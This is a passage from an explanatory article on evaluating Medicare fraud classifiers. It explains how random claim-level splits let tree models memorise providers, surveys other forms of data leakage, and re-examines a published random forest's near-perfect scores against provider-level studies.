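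The precision formula given earlier can correct for balanced validation data, but not for oversampling before the split, because copied or artificial cases have then distorted the recall and false-positive rate used in the formula. Only a new experiment can show how well the model works. In cross-validation, that means splitting the data first and then resampling the training folds separately in each round.

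## Overfitting and the same provider on both sides of the split

Oversampling before the split puts copies of the same fraud record in both the training and validation data. Claims data can have a similar problem without resampling, because one provider submits many claims over several years. If a random split divides those claims between the two sets, a classifier that has learned details of particular providers will be validated on the same providers, so the usual checks for overfitting won't detect the problem.

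### Depth, leaf size and number of trees

A tree's maximum depth is the largest number of tests a case can pass through before it reaches a leaf. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree has at most 16 leaves at depth 4, 256 at depth 8 and 65,536 at depth 16. With more leaves, each leaf holds fewer training cases, so its score depends more on chance.

A minimum leaf size blocks any split that would leave too few cases in a group. If the minimum is one, a leaf can contain a single unusual clinic. A larger minimum helps, but less so when fraud is rare. Suppose a tree trains on the Part B data with a minimum of 50, and an excluded doctor's seven yearly records end up in a leaf with 43 legitimate ones. The leaf's score is 7/50, or 0.14, about 300 times the prevalence, so any other record that falls into it will rank near the top. The minimum would have to be about 15,000 to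 stop those seven records alone from raising a leaf's score above the prevalence.

Adding trees to a random forest makes its average prediction steadier without fitting the training data more closely. In XGBoost, each tree corrects the earlier ones, so adding trees makes the model fit smaller and smaller details of the training data. Researchers therefore have to limit the number of trees in XGBoost as well as their depth.

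Fourkiotis and Tsadiras combined the claims in the Kaggle data into one record for each of 5,410 providers. For their random forest, they settled on 500 trees, a maximum depth of 16 and at least two cases per leaf. The limits on depth and leaf size are loose, since a tree of that depth could have far more leaves than there are providers.

### What the train-validation gap shows

Researchers diagnose overfitting using the train-validation gap, which is the difference between a model's scores on its training data and its validation data. This table shows roughly how, using invented scores.

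| Training AUC | Validation AUC | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.71 | The model is too simple, or the features say little about fraud |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | The model has overfitted |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | The model has learned patterns that hold for new cases |

A near-perfect training score is normal for a random forest and means very little. Each tree trains on a sample containing about 63% of the distinct cases. A fully grown tree puts every case from its sample in a leaf with others of the same label, so about 63 of 100 trees will vote for a training case's own label even if the features are random noise. At a cut-off of 0.5, the forest would get more than 99% of its training cases right without having learned anything useful. The gap between the training and validation scores is informative only because the validation score is supposed to be free of this effect.

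A small gap between training and validation scores doesn't rule out overfitting when both sets contain the same providers. Suppose a program only stores a list of the training providers with their labels. For each claim, it looks up the provider and returns the stored label, or "legitimate" if the provider is not on the list. On a random split of the Kaggle claims, the program would score 100% on the training data and almost 100% on the validation data, so the gap would be close to zero. It would find no fraud in claims from new providers.

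Repeating the split does not expose the problem. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that repeated random splits can give similar scores each time because traits of the same individuals remain on both sides. Stable scores therefore do not show how well the model would perform on individuals it was not trained on. The out-of-bag score, a check built into random forests, has the same weakness. It scores each record using only the trees trained without it, but those trees were usually trained on other claims from the same provider.

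The number of claims also exaggerates how much evidence there is. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the number of independent cases in data that come in groups:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of records, m is the average number per group, and ρ is the correlation between records in the same group. In their example, 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments. In the Kaggle data, all of a provider's claims have the same copied flag, so their labels have a correlation of 1. The roughly 558,000 claims therefore contain only 5,410 independent labels, of which 506 indicate fraud.

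### How a tree identifies a provider

In a random 90:10 split, each claim has a 10% chance of going into the validation data. A provider with 20 claims will have, on average, 18 in training and two in validation. The chance that none of the 20 goes into training is 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Even if a provider has only two claims and one is in the validation data, the other has a 90% chance of being in training.

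With yearly records, the same provider appears on both sides of the split almost as often. If a provider has seven yearly records and one is in the test fold of a fivefold cross-validation, at least one of the other six is in the training data about 99.99% of the time.

To see how the overlap raises the score, suppose a flagged clinic has 200 claims in the Kaggle data. Most of its patients live in one county, and the researcher has attached the clinic's average payment, $312.40, to every claim.

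1. The random split sends about 180 of the claims to training and 20 to validation, all with the clinic's fraud flag.
2. During training, the algorithm finds that a test on the county and two on the average payment leave almost nothing but this clinic's claims in one leaf.
3. Nearly all the training claims in that leaf are flagged, so its score is close to 1.
4. Most of the 20 validation claims have the same county and the same average payment. They fall into the same leaf and get the same score, which agrees with their copied flag.

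The tree has learned to identify this clinic from its figures and assign the clinic's fraud label from the training data. It would give an honest clinic with similar figures the same score.

A few ordinary features are enough to tell many providers apart. Sorting providers into 20 bands by average payment, 20 by average patient age and 20 by the share of patients with diabetes gives 8,000 combinations, more than there are providers in the Kaggle data. Providers are not spread evenly over these combinations, but real data sets have far more than three features.

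*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same effect with a hypothetical model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease in this group, and a model tested on people it has not seen would be right about half the time. But if each person contributes ten records and the records are split at random, the model can learn that 0.4 metres per second is the speed of a healthy person it has already seen. It would reach 100% accuracy by recognising the four people, without learning to detect the disease.

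Saeb and colleagues then tested random forests on real data: 10,299 smartphone recordings of 30 people doing activities such as sitting, standing and walking. When they split the records at random, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. When they kept all of each person's records on the same side of the split, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all 30.

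A lower score alone does not show which split is right, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients and checked each estimate against new simulated people. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record greatly underestimated it. The difference shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart. The Part B results below show that the problem still occurs in a file as large as Medicare's.

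*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes record-level splits as common in digital health. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies, 28 of which split by record. Those 28 had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for the studies that split by person. The studies addressed different problems, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiments.

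Researchers can test directly whether a classifier is recognising individuals. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* first trained classifiers to predict which child had produced each movement record, and the classifiers were right every time. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses among the children, giving all of a child's records the same label. The shuffled diagnoses had no real connection with movement, so accuracy above 50% could come only from recognising children.

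The same test would work on claims if the researcher shuffled the fraud flags among providers, so that all of a provider's claims still shared one flag. Shuffling the flags claim by claim would miss the problem, because the model would no longer have a shared flag to memorise for each provider.

### The provider-separated experiment on Part B

Johnson and Khoshgoftaar ran into the problem while tuning XGBoost on the 80-feature version of their Part B data. Deeper trees kept giving better validation scores, and with no depth limit the AUC rose above 0.99. This made them suspicious, so they re-examined their data and validation method.

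All of an excluded provider's yearly records were generally labeled as fraud. Ordinary cross-validation split those records at random between training and test sets, so a model could train on a doctor's 2014 and 2016 records and then be tested on the 2015 record.

They therefore assigned whole providers to folds, so that no provider appeared in both the training and the validation data, and called this k-fold-by-NPI cross-validation. They then ran XGBoost at a range of depths under both methods.

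| | Ordinary cross-validation | Provider-separated validation |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into each fold | Random provider-year records | All the records of randomly chosen providers |
| Effect of deeper trees on AUC | Rises throughout | Peaks at depth 4, then falls |
| Depth with the best AUC | 32 | 4 |
| Best AUC | About 0.99 | 0.9536 |

The model fit the entire training set at a maximum depth of 8. Beyond that depth, the ordinary validation score kept rising, while performance on unseen providers was already falling. Both validation methods used the same data and algorithm, so the deeper trees were probably learning individual providers.

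A researcher looking for a high validation score and a small train-validation gap would have chosen the deepest trees, which did worse on new providers than trees of depth 4. At depth 32, the training AUC was about 1 and the ordinary validation AUC was about 0.99, a gap of only about 0.01. A drop in AUC from 0.99 to 0.95 makes the share of fraudulent-legitimate pairs ranked in the wrong order more than four times as large.

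Johnson and Khoshgoftaar removed everything that obviously identified a provider, including names, addresses and other geographic details, and used the NPI and the year only to attach labels. The remaining features still described each provider closely. They included 30 statistics about the year's billing, the provider's specialty, the average age of the patients, and the percentage of patients with each of 18 chronic conditions. A kidney specialist's patients and billing, for example, are likely to be similar from one year to the next, so these features together can identify the provider.

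Detailed features also help detect fraud. When Johnson and Khoshgoftaar went from 33 features to 80, XGBoost's AUC on unseen providers rose from 0.9392 to 0.9536, so the extra features contained information about fraud that carried over to other providers. Deleting features until no provider could be identified would have lost that information. Splitting the data by provider keeps it and prevents a classifier from raising its score by recognizing providers from the training set.

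The random forest did much worse than XGBoost on unseen providers. With a maximum depth of 16, its AUC was 0.8717 on Part B (95% confidence interval 0.8660 to 0.8774), 0.8376 on medical equipment and 0.8022 on Part D. Its trees may have been too deep, but Johnson and Khoshgoftaar published the depth comparison only for XGBoost. They also reported no forest result under ordinary cross-validation, where Hancock and colleagues' forest reached 0.989. Recognising providers could account for much of the difference, although Hancock and colleagues' data had a separate row for each procedure code.

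Some more recent studies of the Kaggle data keep all of a provider's claims on the same side of the split. Fourkiotis and Tsadiras grouped their folds by provider. Hyder, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Audit-Ready Healthcare Fraud Screening*, and they warn that random splits of claims overestimate performance.

Even separate providers can be connected. They may share patients, doctors or an owner, and an owner who bills under two NPIs could have one on each side of the split. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) builds a network from the Kaggle data, finds clusters of closely linked providers and patients, and assigns whole clusters to training or testing. This puts 2,600 providers on one side and 2,781 on the other. Keeping the clusters whole made the two sides less alike, with a fraud prevalence of 11% in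 one and 8% in the other.

### Other leaks in claims data

Having the same provider in both the training and test sets is one form of leakage, which is any information that reaches the model in training or testing but would be missing in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types. The table gives examples of these types in claims.

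| Type of leakage | Example with claims |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | Scoring a forest on the claims it trained on |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Filling in missing charges with an average that includes validation claims |
| Feature selection on all the data | Keeping the procedure codes that best separate fraud in the whole file |
| Duplicates | Putting a claim in training and its resubmission in validation |
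| Features the model should not have | Using a field that staff filled in after an investigation |
| Training on later data than the test data | Training on 2019 claims to predict fraud in 2017 |
| Dependent cases | Putting one provider's claims on both sides |
| Unrepresentative test data | Leaving the borderline cases out of the test |

Their survey found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that documented leakage in a total of 294 papers. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. It draws on 41 reviews, none of them about insurance fraud. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

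The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because it depends on which fields researchers have checked. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests it is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled.

Provider averages calculated before the split leak information if they combine training and validation claims. Hyder and colleagues calculated each provider's claim totals and average payments first, then split the data by provider. This is safe because each figure uses only one provider's claims, and those claims all stay on the same side of the split. If the claims were split at random, the same averages would be a serious leak. Every claim from a provider would have identical values, which would effectively identify the provider, and the averages attached to training claims would be calculated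 partly from validation claims.

The problem is worse when a researcher replaces each doctor's identity with the share of that doctor's claims flagged as fraud. If the doctor works for only one provider, that share is 0 or 1, the same as the label the model must predict. Splitting by provider does not help if the calculation used the validation labels. *bioLeak* (2026), a software tool for finding leakage, demonstrates this with simulated data. It keeps each person on one side of the split, adds each person's average outcome as a feature, and measures how much the score rises. Calculating such averages from the training labels alone avoids the problem.

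Insurers often change a claim's record after somebody suspects fraud. *Implementation of Correlation and Regression Models for Health Insurance Fraud* (2021) uses 376,402 health-insurance records, 29,038 of them identified as fraud. Its features include the claim's current status, its settlement date and the amount paid. If the insurer refuses to pay claims that it has found to be fraudulent, a model can identify them from a paid amount of zero. Whether these fields leak the fraud label depends on when the insurer filled them in, so a researcher needs a copy of each record as it stood when the model would have scored it.

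*Healthcare Fraud Detection* (2026), a personal project on Medicare data, found one such feature. A gap in a provider's Medicare enrolment had an AUC of 0.78 on its own, higher than that of the project's measure of drug costs. The project concluded that the gap mostly reflected the exclusion itself, and that using it filled the list of suspects with the wrong providers. The analysis is small and informal, but the explanation is plausible because exclusion ends a provider's right to bill.

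The Part B data may have a milder version of the same problem. A doctor excluded in June can bill Medicare for only half of that year. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's labels include the year of exclusion, and the number of services over the year is one of their model's most important features, so some of the model's success could come from shortened years. Provider-separated validation would not remove this effect, because the shortened years appear in every fold. Scoring the model only on the years before exclusion would show how large the effect is.

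Selecting features on the whole data set before cross-validating can inflate accuracy. Baygin and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 random labels. Among so many features, some will match the labels closely by chance. Choosing the best ones from the whole data set and then cross-validating gave an accuracy of 93.3%. When they repeated the choice inside each training fold, accuracy fell to 51.7%, about what guessing would give.

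Claims data can have thousands of candidate features too. The Part B files contain 7,738 procedure codes, and if none were related to fraud, about 77 would still pass a statistical test at the 1% level. The risk is greatest when there are many features and few known frauds. It should be small for Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's 80 features and 3,954 fraudulent records. Fourkiotis and Tsadiras avoided it by selecting features separately within each fold.

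Some preprocessing leaks hardly matter for decision trees. Rescaling a feature with the average and spread of the whole data set is technically a leak, but it leaves the order of the values unchanged, and a tree's tests depend only on that order.

### Scoring providers the insurer already knows

Insurers might argue that a test on unseen providers is harder than their actual task, because most of their claims come from hospitals and doctors they have paid for years. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, dependence between training and test cases is not leakage if the reported result is meant to apply to data with the same dependence. A model may therefore be trained on the past claims of the providers it is tested on, if its score is meant to apply to known providers.

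A random split is not necessarily right for that purpose. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a published debate about the medical experiments, Varoquaux recommends holding back future measurements for testing when a model will follow people it has already seen. Saeb and his co-authors add that a random split of records suits neither use, because it lets a model use later knowledge of a person's condition to detect the disease in that person's earlier records.

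The same thing happens with insurance labels. Suppose a clinic bills from 2015 to 2019 and investigators catch it in 2019. A random split can put the clinic's 2018 claims, already labelled fraudulent, in the training set and its 2016 claims in the test set. No insurer could have trained on those labels in 2016, because nobody had caught the clinic yet.

Memorised labels would also be of little use in practice. If investigators have already caught a provider, the insurer can look up the name without a classifier. If they have not, the provider's training records are labelled legitimate, and a model that recognises the provider will tend to classify its new claims as legitimate too. Insurers most want to find providers that investigators have missed or that have only recently started to cheat, and memorised labels make a model more likely to overlook them.

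Splitting the data by date matches this use. The model trains on claims up to a given day, with only the labels known on that day, and then scores later claims from the same providers. Researchers should report results separately for providers who had no fraud label when training ended, because a high overall score could come from providers already caught. They cannot run this test on the Kaggle data because its labels have no dates.

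A model can also use a provider's history without learning its label. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026) describes a system that follows Medicare providers over ten quarters. One check looks for procedure codes that are new to a provider, and it applies only to providers seen before the current period. The system leaves out records with future dates and uses enforcement labels only to evaluate the finished scores. Its developers say that this evaluation shows an association with enforcement and does not measure how well the system separates fraud from honest billing.

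Little objects that splitting by person can itself mislead. If people differ greatly, the training and test groups may have different distributions, and leaving someone out of training may remove a pattern the model needed. The score is then too low, and it varies widely when there are few people. He also argues that changing the split measures a confounding factor without removing it. He suggests running both kinds of split and, if the results differ unexpectedly, finding the cause.

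Small numbers are less of a concern for Part B. No provider has more than seven of its 3,954 fraudulent records, so those records come from at least 565 providers. Each fifth of the data therefore holds more than 100 fraudulent providers on average. The confidence interval for XGBoost's AUC is less than 0.01 wide.

Little is right that changing the split does not fix a model by itself. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar tested their models both with and without the same providers on both sides of the split and found that the scores differed. They then limited their trees to a depth of 4, which changed the model as well as the score. But a model that had learned which kinds of provider investigators prefer to pursue would still score well on unseen providers.

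## A random forest with 98.8% validation accuracy, examined

*Application of Standard Machine Learning Models for Medicare Fraud Detection* (Farahmandazad, Danesh and Fazel Najaf Abadi, 2025), published in *Risks*, reports a random forest that classified 98.8% of its validation claims correctly and had an AUC of 1.000. The model was trained on the Kaggle claims, where a random split lets a model score well by recognising providers. An earlier preprint, *ML-Driven Approaches to Combat Medicare Fraud* (Farahmandazad and Danesh, 2025), reports the same scores. The journal version adds the model settings and a list of limitations.

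The researchers take the forest's score as a sign that it generalises to unseen data, and they call the forest and a single decision tree practical for real-world use. They published enough figures for a reader to check much of the basis for these claims.

### Five classifiers on the same claims

The data contained 556,703 claims, of which 38.1% carried a fraud label copied from the provider. Farahmandazad and colleagues filled in missing values, rescaled amounts to between 0 and 1, grouped the diagnosis and procedure codes, and balanced the training classes with SMOTE. Their random forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10, and their single decision tree had the same depth limit.

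They compared these with three other methods. K-nearest neighbours gave each claim the majority label of the five most similar training claims. AdaBoost trained 50 simple models in sequence, giving more weight to the claims that earlier models got wrong. Linear discriminant analysis separated the classes with a single linear boundary.

Each pair in the table gives the training score, then the validation score. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

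| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.992 / 0.988 | 0.985 / 0.970 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.992 / 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.968 / 0.963 | 0.944 / 0.912 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.969 / 0.954 | 0.995 |
| AdaBoost | 0.836 / 0.811 | 0.816 / 0.721 | 0.866 / 0.829 | 0.840 / 0.771 | 0.906 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.895 / 0.792 | 0.853 / 0.683 | 0.955 / 0.852 | 0.901 / 0.758 | 0.884 |
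| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.665 / 0.633 | 0.841 / 0.569 | 0.408 / 0.166 | 0.549 / 0.257 | 0.634 |

The forest's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points between training and validation. That would normally suggest little overfitting, but if the same providers are in both sets, the gap could be small even if the forest had memorised them. The decision tree missed one fraudulent claim out of 21,311. Linear discriminant analysis found only about one in six, and its 63.3% accuracy is barely above the 61.7% a program would get by flagging nothing.

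### Rebuilding the scores from the confusion matrix

The forest's validation results were as follows.

| | Labelled fraudulent | Labelled legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21,281 | 657 | 21,938 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 33,703 | 33,733 |
| Total | 21,311 | 34,360 | 55,671 |

The main measures follow directly:

- Accuracy: (21,281 + 33,703) / 55,671 = 98.8%
- Precision: 21,281 / 21,938 = 97.0%
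- Recall: 21,281 / 21,311 = 99.9%
- False-positive rate: 657 / 34,360 = 1.9%

These agree with the published scores, and the other four matrices contain the same numbers of fraudulent and legitimate claims. However, the discussion in the journal version gives different values for precision and specificity (the true-negative rate).

| Classifier | Precision in the discussion | Precision from the matrix | Specificity in the discussion | Specificity from the matrix |
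|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.2% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Decision tree | 94.7% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| AdaBoost | 74.2% | 72.1% | about 80% | 80.1% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 71.4% | 68.3% | about 80% | 75.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 59.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 92.2% |

The differences between the figures in the discussion and the confusion matrix are small for the random forest, but for linear discriminant analysis they change which error appears to be the main problem. Farahmandazad and colleagues write that the latter model's specificity of 61.0% reflects a tendency to mistake legitimate claims for fraud. A specificity that low would mean about 13,400 false positives, but the matrix has 2,691. The model's main weakness is that it misses 83% of the fraud. The researchers may have taken the figures in the discussion from a different run, though they do not mention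 one.

The matrix also strongly suggests that the researchers set aside a random 10% of individual claims for validation. The validation set has 55,671 claims, which is a tenth of the full 556,703, rounded up. Its share of fraud is also close to the overall share (38.3% versus 38.1%), as a random split would produce.

A random tenth of the providers would be very unlikely to account for a tenth of the claims, because providers differ greatly in size. The 506 providers labelled fraudulent submitted about 419 claims each on average, compared with about 70 for the rest, so the total could easily be off by thousands. The article also never describes keeping each provider's claims together. A claim-level split is therefore close to certain, though the researchers do not state it outright.

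### Gaps and contradictions in the method

Farahmandazad and colleagues explain their use of SMOTE by saying that fraud makes up less than 1% of the claims, but in the same section they put it at about 38%. Only the higher figure fits their data, which has about 1.6 legitimate claims for every fraudulent one. This is a mild imbalance, so the study did not test whether the method can find rare fraud.

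The researchers also report that balancing left 350,000 training records in each class. But the whole data set has only about 344,600 legitimate claims, and setting aside a tenth of the data for validation would leave about 310,000 for training. SMOTE could not make up the difference, because it adds only fraudulent records. They say they also undersampled the legitimate claims, which would reduce the number further.

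The 350,000 may be a loose figure, or it may be a rounded count of all the legitimate claims, which would mean that the team resampled the data before splitting it. In that case the validation claims did not come from the balanced data, since a tenth of that would be about 69,000 records, half of them fraudulent. But the published figures do not rule out that the team trained on the balanced version of the whole data set and then validated on a tenth of the original claims, which the models would already have seen.

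The training scores are consistent with a balanced set that includes artificial frauds. For linear discriminant analysis, the training precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of 7.7%, almost the same as the 7.8% in validation, but recall fell from 41% in training to 17% in validation. A linear model trained on hundreds of thousands of records should not overfit that badly, so a more likely explanation is that the artificial frauds were easier to detect than the real ones.

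The decision tree, by contrast, missed a smaller share of frauds in validation than in training. It missed 0.4% of the training frauds. At that rate it would have missed about 85 in the validation data, but it missed one. The gap between training and validation scores therefore reflects a change in the mix of cases as well as any overfitting.

The article does not make clear which features the models received. It mentions provider IDs as an example of a category with many values, and says the team merged the rarest values and then gave each value its own yes-or-no column. A tree could use a large provider's column to look up that provider's label. But the team also removed features with a variance below 0.01. A yes-or-no column passes that filter only if at least 1% of claims have a "yes", so a provider would need about 5,600 claims, and the average provider has 103. If the team applied the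 filter as described, it removed nearly all the ID columns.

That filter would also have removed the amount paid on each claim. The amounts have a standard deviation of $3,820 and a range of more than $100,000, so rescaling them to between 0 and 1 reduces the standard deviation to less than 0.04 and the variance to less than 0.0015. Discarding such an obvious signal of fraud would be strange, so the team may have applied the filter before rescaling or only to some columns.

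Provider averages are a more likely source of leakage. Before splitting the data, the researchers calculated average claim and reimbursement amounts to represent "overall trends in provider behavior". If they attached those averages to individual claims, a tree could use them to identify the provider without an ID.

The limit on tree depth would not have prevented this. A tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024 leaves, which is too few to give each of the 5,410 providers its own leaf but about twice the 506 labelled fraudulent. A tree would still have to be unusually efficient to sort nearly all 506 into the right leaves, so some other leak may have contributed.

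### The same error rates when fraud is rarer

The forest's precision of 97.0% applies to data in which 38% of claims are labelled fraudulent. Its recall of 99.86% and false-positive rate of 1.91% give the following precision at lower prevalences.

| Prevalence | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3%, as in the validation data | 97.0% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 85.3% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 34.5% | 1.9 |
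| 0.1% | 5.0% | 19 |
| 0.0456%, as in the Part B records | 2.3% | 42 |

If fraud prevalence is under 1%, as the researchers mention, about two thirds or more of the forest's flags would be wrong. Medicare handles roughly 1.1 billion fee-for-service claims a year. If nearly all of them were legitimate, a false-positive rate of 1.91% would produce about 21 million false flags, which is more claims than reviewers now check against medical records.

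The calculation assumes that both error rates stay fixed, which is doubtful for a different set of claims. The 0.0456% is also a share of provider-years, not claims. If the forest did rely on recognising providers, its recall on new ones would be lower and its false-positive rate probably higher. The precision values in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Results with one record per provider

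Several teams have used the same Kaggle data with one record per provider, which keeps each provider on one side of the split.

Fourkiotis and Tsadiras tested eight classifiers this way. Their random forest had a precision of 60.6% and a recall of 59.4%. CatBoost did slightly better, finding 294 of the 506 fraudulent providers and wrongly flagging 165 legitimate ones. The forest's accuracy was 92.4%, only 1.8 percentage points above the 90.6% that would result from flagging no providers.

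In *Benchmarking TabPFN Against Traditional and Relational Models for Provider Fraud Detection*, Argade and Gandeeban say they combined claims by provider to avoid leakage between claims. They compared five models on a single split, using 20% of the providers for testing. TabPFN, a pretrained model, performed best. The test set contained only about 100 fraudulent providers, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

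*Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* includes a simple comparison model, LightGBM with just four features for each provider: the number of claims, the number of patients, and the average and standard deviation of the amounts paid. The table compares this model's results with those of the claim-level forest.

| Study | Model | AUC | AUPRC | F1 |
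|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourkiotis and Tsadiras | Random forest | 0.930 | Not reported | 0.598 |
| Fourkiotis and Tsadiras | CatBoost | 0.933 | Not reported | 0.608 |
| Hyder and colleagues | LightGBM | 0.939 | 0.699 | 0.666 |
| Argade and Gandeeban | TabPFN | 0.960 | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* | LightGBM, four features | 0.93 | 0.67 | Not reported |
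| Farahmandazad and colleagues | Random forest on single claims | 1.000 | Not reported | 0.984 |

The provider-level results are similar, although the teams chose different features and models. They are also good, since random guessing would give an AUPRC of only about 0.09, but none comes close to the claim-level forest. With an AUC of 0.93 to 0.96, a model comparing a fraudulent provider with a legitimate one ranks the legitimate one as more suspicious 4% to 7% of the time. The forest's AUC rounds to 1.000, so it makes the same mistake with at most 0.05% of pairs of claims.

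The F1 scores are harder to compare because F1 depends on prevalence. If Fourkiotis and Tsadiras's forest kept its error rates but 38.3% of the cases were fraudulent, its precision would rise to about 90% and its F1 to about 0.71. A cut-off chosen for that prevalence might raise the F1 further. So the difference in prevalence explains part of the gap between 0.598 and 0.984, but apparently not most of it.

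Scoring claims instead of providers also gives large providers more weight in the result, since a provider with 1,000 claims counts 1,000 times. Large providers may be easier to classify, because fraudulent providers submit about six times as many claims on average as other providers. Even if no provider appears in both the training and validation data, a claim-level model could therefore legitimately score higher than a provider-level one, though how much higher is unknown.

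Still, it is odd that the claim-level model does so much better, because the label describes the provider, and one claim normally contains less information about a provider than all of its claims do. A fraudulent hospital presumably submits routine claims that look like any other hospital's. The forest flagged 99.9% of the claims from providers labelled fraudulent, so it must have flagged nearly all their routine ones. It could hardly have done this without features that describe or identify the provider.

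### Leakage as an explanation

Farahmandazad and colleagues explain their results differently, arguing that fraud involves complicated combinations of features, which forests and trees can learn but a linear model cannot. They also suggest distances become less informative with hundreds of features, which would explain the weaker scores of k-nearest neighbours.

The order of the five models does not show which explanation is right, because memorising providers would produce much the same ranking. A tree can isolate one provider by combining several tests, which a single linear boundary cannot do. K-nearest neighbours compares claims on all features at once, so the few features that identify the provider may have little influence.

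The provider-level studies give some reason to favour leakage. With one record per provider, simple linear models do about as well as complicated ones. In Fourkiotis and Tsadiras's comparison, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.931 and a random forest had 0.930. In Argade and Gandeeban's test, logistic regression had 0.953 and TabPFN had 0.960. If fraud in this data could be detected only through complicated combinations of features, logistic regression should have fallen well behind. This evidence is indirect, because totalling a provider's claims may let a linear model detect fraud that it could not detect from single claims.

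In the journal article, the researchers acknowledge that the labels record suspected fraud, not legally verified cases, and that the share of fraud in the data is not the true rate in Medicare. They say the true rate is substantially lower, citing government audit reports, although GAO has found no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare. They also warn that models may memorise artificial patterns created by SMOTE, and note that they tested only standard methods.

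The paper does not discuss having the same provider in both the training and validation data. It suggests cross-validation with stratified folds, which each have the same share of fraud. Stratifying does not keep a provider's claims in one fold, so this overlap could still keep the scores near 99%. Testing on independent data and on cases verified by audit, which the paper also suggests, would be more informative.

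The published figures establish the scores and make it almost certain that the data was split by claim. Leakage is an inferred explanation for the near-perfect results. It is consistent with the split, the provider averages and the lower scores in provider-level studies, but none of these measures how much leakage raised the scores.

Measuring that would require a rerun with the same features, models and settings, but with each provider's claims kept entirely in training or entirely in validation, and SMOTE applied after the split. If the forest's AUC fell to the level of the provider-level studies or below, shared providers or early resampling would explain most of its advantage. If it stayed near 1.000, the next step would be to check whether any feature reveals the label. If none did, the forest would have found a pattern that the provider-level studies missed.

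## Tests on later years, other insurers and randomly audited claims

Splitting claims by provider tests a classifier on providers it has not seen, but the claims on both sides of the split come from the same insurer and the same years. An insurer would use the classifier on next year's claims, when payment rules and fraud schemes may have changed. Testing on later years or on another insurer's claims shows whether the classifier still scores well when rules and schemes differ. These tests still rely on existing fraud labels, so estimating how much fraud a classifier misses also requires auditing some claims at random.

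### Why next year's claims look different

Medicare used to set its own prices for medical equipment, then switched to competitive bidding. In *Competition and Fraud in Health Care*, Diwan, Eliason and colleagues (2026) found that legitimate firms left the market after the switch, while fraudulent firms, which had lower costs, gained market share. A supplier that never ships the braces it bills for can afford to bid very low. If a classifier trained on claims from before the switch were used afterward, fraudulent suppliers would make up a larger share of the market than they did in its training data.

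The rules also affect what form fraud takes. Under fee-for-service, a dishonest hospital earns more by billing for extra services. China has been replacing this with payments based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. Zhu (2026), in *From expansion to intelligent governance*, reviews 61 publications on Chinese health insurance and describes how some hospitals responded by upcoding, splitting one stay into several, or shifting costs to other kinds of service. A classifier that had learned to detect too many services per patient could miss these practices.

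Enforcement can change ordinary care too. In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) studied lawsuits against hospitals that admitted too many patients from their emergency departments. The lawsuits reduced admission rates by 3.6 percentage points without increasing mortality. A previously typical admission rate might therefore look suspicious after the lawsuits.

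Some changes are purely clerical. Herland, Bauder and Khoshgoftaar (2019), in *The effects of class rarity on the evaluation of supervised healthcare fraud*, found that CMS had renamed several specialties in its 2016 files, such as "Obstetrics/Gynecology", which became "Obstetrics and Gynecology". A model with a yes-or-no column for each specialty would treat the new name as a new specialty. The researchers matched the names where they could and removed specialties that appeared in only the earlier or the later files, such as "Hospitalist", which was new in 2016.

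Fraud researchers rarely discuss such changes. Only two of the 33 studies that Al-Ansary reviewed named changing fraud as a limitation.

### Fraud labels arrive years late

A provider gets an LEIE label only after an investigation, a legal or licensing decision and an exclusion. Private insurers also face delays. Baruah, Mudigonda and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning Models with Business Rule Triggers to Boost Performance*, write that insurers identify only a few frauds, often years after they occurred. The number of labels also depends on how many cases prosecutors take on. According to Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, prosecutors' caseloads vary with their budgets and with the money, political benefit or career advancement they can expect from a case.

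The effect of delay is probably visible in the number of fraud labels that Herland and colleagues found for each year of Medicare data.

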